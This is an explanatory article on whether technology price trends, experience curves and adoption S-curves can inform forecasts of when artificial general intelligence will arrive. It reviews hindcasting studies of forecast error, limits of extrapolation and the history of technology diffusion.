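# Whether technology adoption curves and price trends inform timelines for artificial general intelligence

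## What are price trends, adoption curves and AGI timelines, and how could one bear on another?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A program that does only one kind of work, such as playing chess or translating contracts, does not qualify, however good it is. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will first exist, usually given as a probability distribution over years. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2090. The year at the 50% mark, here 2040, is the median.

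A price trend tracks what a technology costs from year to year, and an adoption curve plots the share of possible users who have taken it up. Both often follow regular shapes, so people are tempted to extend them into the future, and some have used them to forecast when AGI will arrive.

### The thing forecast

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already coined it. The term has more than one meaning, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists several rival forecasting targets. Expert surveys often use the target "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. Other forecasts concern AI's effect on the whole economy and set no test of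 ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures AI systems against that standard in ten areas of human cognition, including memory and perception, using adapted psychological tests. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems instead of setting a single threshold. It rates how well a system performs, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and how broad its abilities are, with a separate scale for autonomy, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains.

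These differences affect forecast dates. Matching a typical worker is easier than matching a skilled one, so a forecaster can expect the first years before the second without contradiction. Extrapolating a trend to AGI also requires deciding which point on the trend line counts as AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, much of the difficulty in judging how close AGI is comes from unclear measurement of general intelligence.

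### Prices that fall

The sticker price of a technology is a poor guide to its progress. Suppose a laptop cost 1,000 dollars five years ago and a new one costs the same today, after adjusting for inflation, but does four times as many computations per second. The constant-quality price of computing, which is what the same performance costs at different dates, has fallen by three quarters. Price-performance is the inverse, the performance that a dollar buys, and it has quadrupled.

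Holding quality constant is hard. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one "unit" of each technology, and conceded that this is crude. A transistor inside a modern chip differs from the separate component that was once called a transistor. A computer has speed, storage and size as well as a price, and no single number captures all of them.

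Two formulas describe how such prices tend to fall. The better known takes its name from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In its generalised form, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply to many technologies, it holds that costs drop exponentially, at a rate that differs from one technology to the next:

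$$p(t) = B\,e^{-mt}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the price after $t$ years, $B$ is the starting price and $m$ is the rate of decline. The price falls by the same percentage every year. With $m = 0.35$, it falls by about 30% a year and halves roughly every two years. On a chart with a logarithmic price axis, where each step up multiplies the price by the same factor, the price follows a straight line sloping down.

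The other formula, Wright's law or the experience curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's work on aircraft costs in 1936. It replaces time with cumulative production, the total number of units that producers have ever made:

$$p = B\,X^{-s}$$

$X$ is cumulative production, $B$ is now the price of the first unit and $s$ sets the strength of the effect. Every doubling of $X$ multiplies the price by $2^{-s}$, so with $s = 0.32$ each doubling lowers the price by about 20%. The usual interpretation is learning by doing, in which manufacturers find cheaper ways to make a product as they produce more of it.

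If every factory making a product shut for five years, its price would stay the same under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's law. Ordinarily, the two laws are hard to tell apart. When cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, substituting $X = e^{gt}$ into Wright's formula gives $p = B\,e^{-sgt}$, which is Moore's formula with $m = sg$. Nagy and colleagues credit this observation to Sahal. Moore's law gives a price for a given year directly, but a forecaster who wants a date from Wright's law must first forecast production, because that law gives a price for a given amount of production.

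Neither formula is guaranteed to forecast accurately. Researchers estimate the errors by hindcasting, which means applying a method only to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

### Uptake that levels off

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all, as Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, describe. Plotted over time this makes an S-curve, or sigmoid, and the usual formula for it is the logistic:

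$$Q(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

$Q(t)$ is the level of adoption at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling it approaches, and $k$ is the growth rate in the earliest phase. The date $t_0$ is the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. On a logistic curve, this happens when adoption reaches half the ceiling. With $L$ at 100% of users and $k = 0.44$ per year, adoption takes ten years to climb from 10% to 90%.

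The shape follows from a simple rule, which *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) sets out along with several variants. Adoption grows at the rate $kQ(1 - Q/L)$. While $Q$ is small, the bracket is close to one, so growth is roughly proportional to the number of existing users, which makes it exponential. As $Q$ nears $L$, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows, because few people are left to adopt. Some of the variants put the inflection point before or after the halfway mark.

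The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one good with another as relative prices change. If electric cars become 10% cheaper relative to petrol cars and people respond by buying 20% more electric cars for each petrol car, the elasticity is about 2. If they buy only 5% more, it is about 0.5. The cheaper good's share of spending on the two goods rises when the elasticity is above one, because the extra purchases outweigh the lower price, and falls when it is below one.

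Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, use this number to derive adoption curves from price curves. They also list reasons why it may be low. Existing contracts bind buyers and finding information takes effort, though such frictions can ease with time. The two kinds of car also drive differently. Regulation and infrastructure matter too. For example, a driver with nowhere to charge an electric car will not switch to one for a modest discount. In their AI example, the competing goods are human work and machine work.

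### From a trend to AGI

People bring these trends to bear on AGI in three ways.

One way to connect them is to treat the history of technology as a general reason to expect steady or abrupt progress. Nagy and colleagues treat each technology as a draw from a large family whose members behave alike except for their particular rates, so data on aluminium or beer can help with a forecast for solar panels. Someone who puts AI in the same family can argue that, if most technologies improve by a fairly constant percentage each year, AI is unlikely to leap to AGI overnight. But if history contains many discontinuities, single advances each equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, then a long record without one is less reassuring. Used this way, trends bear on the pace and manner of AI's progress but don't supply a date by themselves.

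Another way does produce a date. The forecaster picks an input to AI, most often the amount of computing that a dollar buys, chooses a level that should be enough for AGI, and reads off the year in which the curve gets there. The level might come from an estimate of how many operations per second a human brain performs, or from a guess at the necessary training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. If computing has to fall from its present price $B$ to some target price $p^*$, Moore's formula gives a waiting time of

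$$t^* = \frac{\ln(B/p^*)}{m}$$

Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the level shifts the forecast by only a limited number of years. At $m = 0.35$, setting the target price ten times too high puts the forecast off by between six and seven years. An error in the rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. A thousandfold fall in price takes about 20 years at $m = 0.35$ and nearly 28 at $m = 0.25$.

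The remaining approach uses AI's own market to judge how far the technology has come, looking at the price of AI systems, the number of people and firms that use them, and the revenue they earn. Providers of language models quote prices per token (a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one), and companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The reasoning is that a machine able to do most cognitive work would undercut wages across the economy and customers would rush to buy it. The strength of sales might therefore indicate how close AGI is.

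All of these arguments hold only if the trend continues, a known level on it corresponds to AGI, and reaching that level is enough to produce AGI.

For computing per dollar, the trend continues if chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate. The correspondence holds if, for example, operations per second are the relevant measure and the estimate for the brain is about right. Even if both conditions are met, the forecast could fail, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs suitable software, written or trained, to do anything intelligent. Sufficiency is the claim that this software will be ready when the hardware is, or soon after.

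The argument from revenue has different weak points. There is no agreed sales figure that would mark AGI, and a company could in principle reach any plausible figure by selling a very useful but narrow product to many customers. The argument from the general history of technology depends on the same links, though they are easy to overlook. Even if AI will improve steadily, we can't infer when AGI will arrive without knowing how many years of steady improvement separate present systems from it.

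Uncertainty compounds across the links in this argument. A forecaster who gives the trend an 80% chance of continuing, and each of the two further links an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, should be only about 51% confident in the whole chain. If a link fails, AGI may still arrive by another route, and sooner. If the level is sufficient, AGI should arrive no later than the date the trend reaches it. Arguing from the same curve that AGI will *not* arrive before that date requires separate support for the claim that the level is necessary.

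### Why an adoption curve is not a capability curve

Writers use "S-curve" for both the spread of a technology and its performance. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) draws an S-curve with performance on the vertical axis, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, gives the logistic formula for performance, with $L$ as the upper limit to technological progress. The two kinds of curve can look identical, but they differ in what is known about $L$.

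The share of people who use any technology, including AI, cannot exceed 100% by definition. Adoption may stall well below that limit, but if 60% of firms already use a tool, the share cannot double. Performance has no limit by definition. Physics presumably sets one, but where is unclear, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes the growth in components per chip as likely to stop only at "uncertain limits". Prices cannot fall below zero, but an exponentially falling price never reaches zero. Any limit in a forecast of capability or price is therefore an assumption or an estimate.

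Totals such as tokens processed or industry revenue describe use, but they are like capability in this respect. Existing customers may keep using more even after a market runs out of new ones.

So a flattening adoption curve is weak evidence about ability. If every office worker began using a chatbot tomorrow, the curve of users would go flat, but the chatbot might keep improving for decades or never improve again. It matters more for timelines that ability can be high while adoption is low. The first AGI would have almost no users on the day it first ran, perhaps inside a single laboratory.

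A different difficulty with capability and price trends is that early data cannot show whether there is a ceiling ahead or how high it is. Well before the inflection point, the logistic formula reduces to approximately $L\,e^{k(t - t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. *Technological forecasting*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, says both that extending an exponential quickly leads to enormous changes and that real exponentials have always stopped somewhere. Both sides of the argument about AGI can cite the same trend because the data so far fit a curve that continues to AGI as well as one that levels off before it, and the data do not show what point on the trend would correspond to AGI.

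## How well do past price trends predict later prices?

Nagy and colleagues tested six price formulas on 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. Two of the formulas were Moore's law and Wright's law. Goddard's formula predicts cost from the current year's output, assuming that large-scale production is cheaper per unit and that past experience doesn't reduce cost. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula uses current output and cumulative production, while Nordhaus's uses cumulative production and time. The sixth formula is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

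The researchers used every formula to forecast each technology's past costs from many different starting years. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of double the actual cost counts as just as wrong as a forecast of half of it.

Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, slightly ahead of Moore's law, which fell behind mainly at long horizons. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience has an effect beyond that of production scale. Having more parameters to fit hurt the hybrid formulas' forecasts. Nordhaus's formula matched past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Flexible formulas can forecast poorly because they fit random variation in past data that does not recur.

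Nagy and colleagues report that forecast errors typically grow by 2.5% a year. This figure refers to the square root of the logarithmic error, which rises by about 0.025 with each additional year, so it does not mean that a ten-year forecast is off by 25%. Leaving aside the error already present at the start, the square root reaches 0.25 after ten years and 0.5 after twenty. The logarithmic error itself therefore quadruples when the horizon doubles, from about 0.06 to 0.25.

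Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The uncertainty grows from a factor of two in either direction after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

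### Why Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie

Wright's law and Moore's law predict prices almost equally well because, as Sahal observed, Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with $m = sg$, when cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$. If yearly output grows exponentially at a steady rate, cumulative production grows at the same rate.

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* gives a 28% fall in the price of battery packs for every doubling of cumulative production, and production growth of 60% a year. At that pace, production doubles about every 18 months, so prices fall roughly 20% a year. Extending this annual trend gives the same price forecasts as Wright's law (28% per doubling) for as long as production growth holds steady.

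Nagy and colleagues estimated $s$, $m$ and $g$ separately for each of their technologies and found that $s$ was very close to $m/g$ in most cases. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended Sahal's argument to noisy data, using 51 products. They showed that when production grows at a constant rate, forecasts from the two laws have errors of the same expected size. Wright's law could forecast better if the growth of cumulative production varied a lot from year to year, because the variation would help to estimate $s$ more precisely. But cumulative production smooths out changes in yearly output, so its growth rarely varies enough to help.

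Wright's law won narrowly in these hindcasts, but the researchers had supplied it with the actual production figures. Lafond and colleagues assumed throughout that future production was known. In a real forecast, any error in predicted production would carry over into the predicted price. For a forecast of business as usual, they consider Moore's law just as good and more convenient. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if production sped up or slowed down, provided that production drives the price.

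### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They treated the logarithm of the price, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - m + \varepsilon_t$$

In the random walk model, the log price falls by $m$ on average each year, plus or minus a random shock $\varepsilon_t$ whose typical size (standard deviation) is $K$. If a shortage pushes the price up by 15% one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line. A fixed trend line, which Nagy and colleagues used, treats the same increase as a temporary departure from the trend. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

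Suppose a forecaster has a record of $N$ yearly changes, estimates $m$ from their average, and looks $\tau$ years ahead. If the shocks are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the forecast log price is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{N}\right)$$

The first term comes from the $\tau$ future shocks, whose variances add up. The second comes from not knowing the true rate of decline. The estimated rate is an average over $N$ noisy yearly changes, so it has variance $K^2/N$, and an error in it accumulates over $\tau$ years, which multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Because $K$ must also be estimated from the record, Farmer and Lafond's full formula for the error relative to the estimated $K$ includes a further factor, $(N-1)/(N-3)$, which is close to one unless the record is short.

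Take a product whose log price falls by 0.10 a year with yearly noise of 0.10, and suppose there are 20 yearly changes on record. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the spread is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{20 + \frac{20^2}{20}} \approx 0.63$$

in logs, or a factor of 1.9 either way. The central forecast is that the product will cost about 14% of today's price. A range of one standard deviation, which should contain the outcome about two times in three, runs from 7% to 25%.

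AGI forecasts need a date, so the error in the price forecast has to be converted into years. Dividing the 20-year forecast error of 0.63 by the yearly drop of 0.10, both in log price, gives about six years. The trend reaches 14% of today's price in 20 years, but the price could plausibly get there after 14 years or after 26. With only five yearly changes on record, the error would be ten years. With an endless record, it would still be four and a half years, because future shocks would remain unpredictable.

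Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. The researchers attribute the excess to shocks that persist, so that a year of unusually fast decline tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this and set it at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Averaging direct estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, too low to account for the errors. The parameter is therefore partly a correction factor, though a single value fit the errors at nearly all 20 horizons. It widens the spread in the example above to a factor of about 2.4 in price and between eight and nine years in the date.

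Longer records improved the forecasts by about as much as expected if each technology's price falls at a stable rate. The tests also gave little evidence of errors more extreme than the model allows. But prices that fall faster are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly decline. The table applies the simple formula, which assumes independent shocks, to rates and noise levels from Farmer and Lafond, again using 20 years of price changes to forecast 20 years ahead.

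| Technology | Yearly fall (logs) | Yearly noise (logs) | Spread in price, either way | Spread in date, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 4.6 | 3 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 11 | 5 years |
| Acrylic fibre | 0.10 | 0.06 | factor of 1.5 | 4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 2.6 | 9 years |
| Magnesium | 0.04 | 0.09 | factor of 1.8 | 14 years |

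The price of memory chips is far harder to forecast than the price of magnesium, but the date when it will reach a given level is much easier to forecast. When prices fall quickly, even a large error in the price forecast corresponds to an error of only a few years in the date.

One genuine forecast can now be checked. Farmer and Lafond's data on solar modules ended in 2013, at 82 cents per watt, with an average decline of about 10% a year. Extending that decline by ten years gives about 30 cents in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) lists a typical 2023 module cost of 26 cents, in 2020 dollars, which are worth slightly less than the dollars in the forecast. The error is small for a ten-year forecast, and much smaller than the method would lead one to expect. But this is only one case, and solar is the technology that this group of researchers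 has followed most closely.

### Which technologies get into the tests

These studies include only technologies with a usable price history. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. That requirement excluded inventions that failed before reaching the market and products that sold for a few years and disappeared. Many of the series cover industrial chemicals, and those data stop abruptly because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book.

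Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year in logs over the sample. The exclusion makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it relies on each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the start of the record would not have had. Someone extrapolating an early fall in price cannot know whether the technology will turn out like solar power or like nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hold up when they vary which data they include, so the selection may do little harm to the error formula, but it does limit the range of technologies to which the formula applies.

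Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer co-wrote all three hindcasting papers and their datasets overlap heavily.

A trend that predicts prices well over twenty years may not do so over fifty. Nagy and colleagues cite work finding that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate is at best a short-run approximation for the price of computing. The slope of an experience curve can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching payloads into space follows Wright's law closely, but a statistical test suggests faster improvement per doubling since about 2010. Extending the earlier slope would have overestimated later launch costs.

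### Does making more of something lower its price?

When prices fall as production grows, either may cause the other. Manufacturers may find ways to cut costs as they gain experience, or lower prices may attract buyers, leading manufacturers to produce more. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to the product, such as better materials from another industry.

Nordhaus devised a small model that shows how misleading the correlation can be. Suppose cost falls by $a$ a year for outside reasons and production has no effect on it whatever. Demand grows by $d$ a year in any case, and each 1% fall in price adds $\eta$% to sales. Production then grows at $a\eta + d$, and anyone who plots cost against cumulative production will find an experience curve with exponent

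$$s = \frac{a}{a\eta + d}$$

With $a = 0.05$, $d = 0.10$ and $\eta = 1$, the exponent is one third. Each doubling of production seems to lower the price by 21%, even though no learning has taken place in the industry.

Estimating the effects of time and production together fails in ordinary data, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that it is almost indistinguishable from the passage of time. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) therefore studied American military production in the Second World War, when output did not grow steadily. Demand for tanks and aircraft depended mainly on military needs rather than price, and output surged and later fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed for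 each car kept falling.

The researchers assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices. They found that, on average, growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The effect of experience varied widely between products, from steeply lowering costs to making little difference. Wartime factories also ran at full capacity, often under contracts that gave them little reason to economise, so the even split may not apply to a modern chip plant.

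How much of a price decline comes from experience matters to a forecaster when the growth rate of production changes. If half does, an investment boom should speed up the decline and a slump should slow it, but each by less than Wright's law alone would imply.

### When part of the cost stops falling

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036 at current growth rates, so deployment has to slow down before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. At its recent rate of decline, solar's cost would fall by that difference in three to five years, which is small compared with the other uncertainty in a forecast that long.

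Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The more troublesome finding is that for wind, the remaining costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data, even though turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year. They suggest that bigger turbines save money on equipment but are harder to put up. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and installing them has become routine.

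The total cost of wind power is therefore the sum of a shrinking part and a roughly constant one:

$$p(t) = c + A\,e^{-mt}$$

When a technology's cost is the sum of a shrinking part and a constant part $c$, the total is hard to distinguish from Moore's law while the shrinking part dominates, but later levels off towards $c$. Baumgärtner and Farmer put this floor at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour for wind, which they expect to cost 43 dollars in 2050, about five times the price of solar. A forecaster who extended only the trend in total cost would miss the floor. Finding it required separate data on the components, but even these data only describe the past, and someone may yet work out how to install large turbines cheaply.

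### Do experts do better?

Experts can know things that a fitted curve doesn't include, such as that a factory is under construction or a component is reaching its limits. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, examined whether such knowledge improves forecasts. They compared the accuracy of past expert forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with that of forecasts from four simple statistical methods, all based on Moore's or Wright's law.

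The statistical methods did better than the experts. Their ranges, which were meant to contain the true cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow. Their central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident.

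Experts and models both underestimated how fast costs would fall. Their central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from one of the institutes involved. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. The six technologies were therefore not independent trials. No forecast covered more than ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

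Expert forecasts of battery prices were also too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a price of around 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. Social pressure may be one reason for such caution. Gambhir, an energy analyst, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years, even though solar prices have fallen that fast.

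Technology forecasts have been too pessimistic in some cases and too optimistic in others, depending on the technology and the period. Farmer and Lafond mention that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low for decades, by a factor of about three. In their own hindcasts, progress at horizons beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend predicted, though there are few data at those horizons. There is therefore no standard correction for an extrapolated price.

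Forecasts are sometimes wrong because they start from the wrong price. The large economic models behind many climate scenarios long overestimated the future cost of renewables, and Baumgärtner and Farmer found that most of the solar scenarios they examined are still above their own central forecast. Much of the gap disappears once they correct the scenarios' outdated figures for current prices.

### What carries over to AGI

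All of these tests use products that people already make and sell. The error formula requires a current price and at least four yearly price changes, and AGI has neither. Wright's formula starts from the first unit produced, so it cannot predict when someone will build that unit. A technology can still progress without being produced. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work by Funk and Magee that found substantial technical improvement before technologies reached the market, when they had no production or price history.

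Forecasters who use price trends to predict when AGI will arrive therefore extend the price trend of something else, usually computing. The hindcasts support that part of the forecast fairly well. They also suggest that its uncertainty over twenty years is a few years either way for a technology whose price falls as fast as that of transistors, and a decade or more for slower technologies. They don't test the step from cheap computing to AGI, because none of them used the price of any of the 62 technologies to forecast a different invention.

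That step can easily add as much error as the trend. If the target price is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 23 years when the log price falls by 0.10 a year, and by nearly five years when it falls by 0.50. Both shifts are larger than the spread from the price trend itself under the simple formula.

Researchers who forecast the cost of young technologies face a milder version of the same problem. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that reasonable models with the same learning rate can give materially different projections. The models differ, for instance, in whether they assume that experience in one region lowers costs in another. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that new technologies have too little deployment data for an experience curve, and that experts do poorly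 when asked directly to estimate the future costs of these technologies.

In one recommended method, Sievert and colleagues ask experts how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, then use the learning rate of established technologies with similar features. Tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave ranges that overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. But the experts need a design to rate, and nobody can yet supply one for AGI.

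## Do new technologies spread faster than old ones, and would that be a sign of AGI?

People buy more of a technology as it gets cheaper, so its uptake partly reflects its price. Some writers also treat the speed of uptake as evidence of how fast technology in general is advancing. Within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, at least two in five working-age Americans used generative AI, which is software like ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. Its early uptake was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet. Whether that bears on AGI depends on what makes a technology spread quickly.

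### Why uptake follows an S-curve

The economist Zvi Griliches made the S-curve a standard tool in 1957 with a study of hybrid corn, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed. These curves let researchers compare when adoption took off in different places, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where switching was more profitable. Four years later, Edwin Mansfield applied a similar method to twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, where firms mostly had to buy new equipment, a much bigger commitment than trying a different seed.

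Economists explain the S-shape of adoption curves in two main ways. One is that potential users differ, so a product is worthwhile at first only for the few who gain most from it, then for the large middle group, and finally for everyone else. The other is that users learn from one another, which produces logistic growth.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods, combines learning with independent choice. Innovators buy on their own initiative and imitators buy because others have done so:

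$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (\alpha + \beta F)(1 - F)$$

$F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, $\alpha$ is the strength of innovation, and $\beta$ is the strength of imitation. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ per year, uptake is fastest after nine years. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.03 with the same $\beta$, the peak comes after six years. A product that many people can try at launch therefore gets through its slow early phase sooner.

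Narayanan and Pace derive an S-curve without any imitation. In their model, buyers choose between an established good at a constant price and a new good whose price follows Moore's law. If that price falls at the rate $m$ and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma$, the number of new units sold per old unit grows at the rate $\sigma m$, and the new good's share of all units sold is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma m (t - t_0)}}$$

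This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of $k = \sigma m$.

Suppose the new good's price falls by 30% a year, which makes $m$ about 0.36, and the elasticity $\sigma$ is 3. The log of the ratio of new units to old then rises by 1.07 a year, so the ratio nearly triples annually and the new good goes from 10% to 90% of units in about four years. Its share of spending rises more slowly because each unit keeps getting cheaper. The log of the ratio of spending on the two goods rises by $(\sigma - 1)m$, or 0.71 a year, so the new good takes about six years to go from 10% to 90% of spending.

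The elasticity affects how abruptly buyers switch. In this example, the new good's climb from 10% to 90% of units takes four years at an elasticity of 3 and eight years at 1.5. The elasticity doesn't affect when the new good reaches half of all units. If buyers like the two goods equally, that happens when their prices are equal, which takes six and a half years here if the new good starts out ten times as expensive.

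Narayanan and Pace apply the model to competition between AI and human workers by treating better output at the same price as a price cut. Using 16 points read off a chart for Meta's Llama 3.1 model, they estimate that ten times as much computation adds about ten percentage points to the score on a test of science questions. They then assume that each tenfold increase in computation lowers AI's quality-adjusted price by about 10%. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a rate they cite, and the elasticity is 3, AI's share of the work would take more than twenty years to rise from 10% to 90%.

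That result depends heavily on how test scores relate to value for a customer. A few points might separate a translation that needs complete rewriting from one a publisher can use, in which case the effective price would drop much faster. Narayanan and Pace mention a Swedish publisher that uses machine translation only for genres such as crime and romance, where the switch has happened, while it has hardly begun in literary fiction.

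In this model, people adopt a new good quickly when its price falls fast and it is a close substitute for the old one. A product that does only one thing can meet both conditions, so a cheap program that only translates romance novels could take over its market in a few years.

### How long technologies used to take

The broadest historical evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The paper found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, though it varied a great deal.

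Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. This lag differs from the time a technology takes to reach a given share of users. The researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of each country's usage curve, which is steepest just after arrival and then bends. The average covers only the 57% of country-technology pairs whose estimates were both plausible and precise.

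| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across the whole sample, the adoption lag shrinks by 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. In advanced economies, it shrinks by 0.7% a year and halves about every century. The year of invention accounts for only a fifth of the variation in log lags in those economies.

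Solar power and electric cars don't fit the pattern. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Both remained far too expensive for ordinary use for decades, so their lags were mostly time spent waiting for the price to fall. By contrast, Fink and colleagues date 4G from a commercial launch, when the technology was ready to sell.

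The data are also biased towards short lags for recent inventions. They end in 2023, so any technology from around 2009 that will take forty years to reach a country is missing from the sample. Some of the measured acceleration is probably real, since the telephone took decades to reach countries that mobile phones reached quickly, but how much is uncertain.

Countries that have a technology also differ in how much they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies, once they have a technology, use it about half as intensively as advanced economies do. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed over two centuries while the gap in eventual use had widened. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*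 that technologies no longer follow a logistic S-curve once researchers measure how much each adopter uses them as well as how many adopters there are.

### Kurzweil's argument from the telephone to the web

The futurist Ray Kurzweil sees shrinking adoption times as part of a general acceleration in technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that progress accelerates because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. He estimated that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in method, doubles roughly every decade. Kurzweil (2006) illustrated the claim with adoption times. By his figures, the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population, and the World Wide Web took seven years. He expects the acceleration to continue until human and machine intelligence merge around 2045, as DeSilver (2014) reports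 in *The ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption*.

Fink and colleagues' data also show newer technologies spreading faster. Their lags of 51 years for the telephone and 6 for the internet are close to Kurzweil's figures, though they measure arrival in dozens of countries, while Kurzweil's measure uptake by a quarter of Americans.

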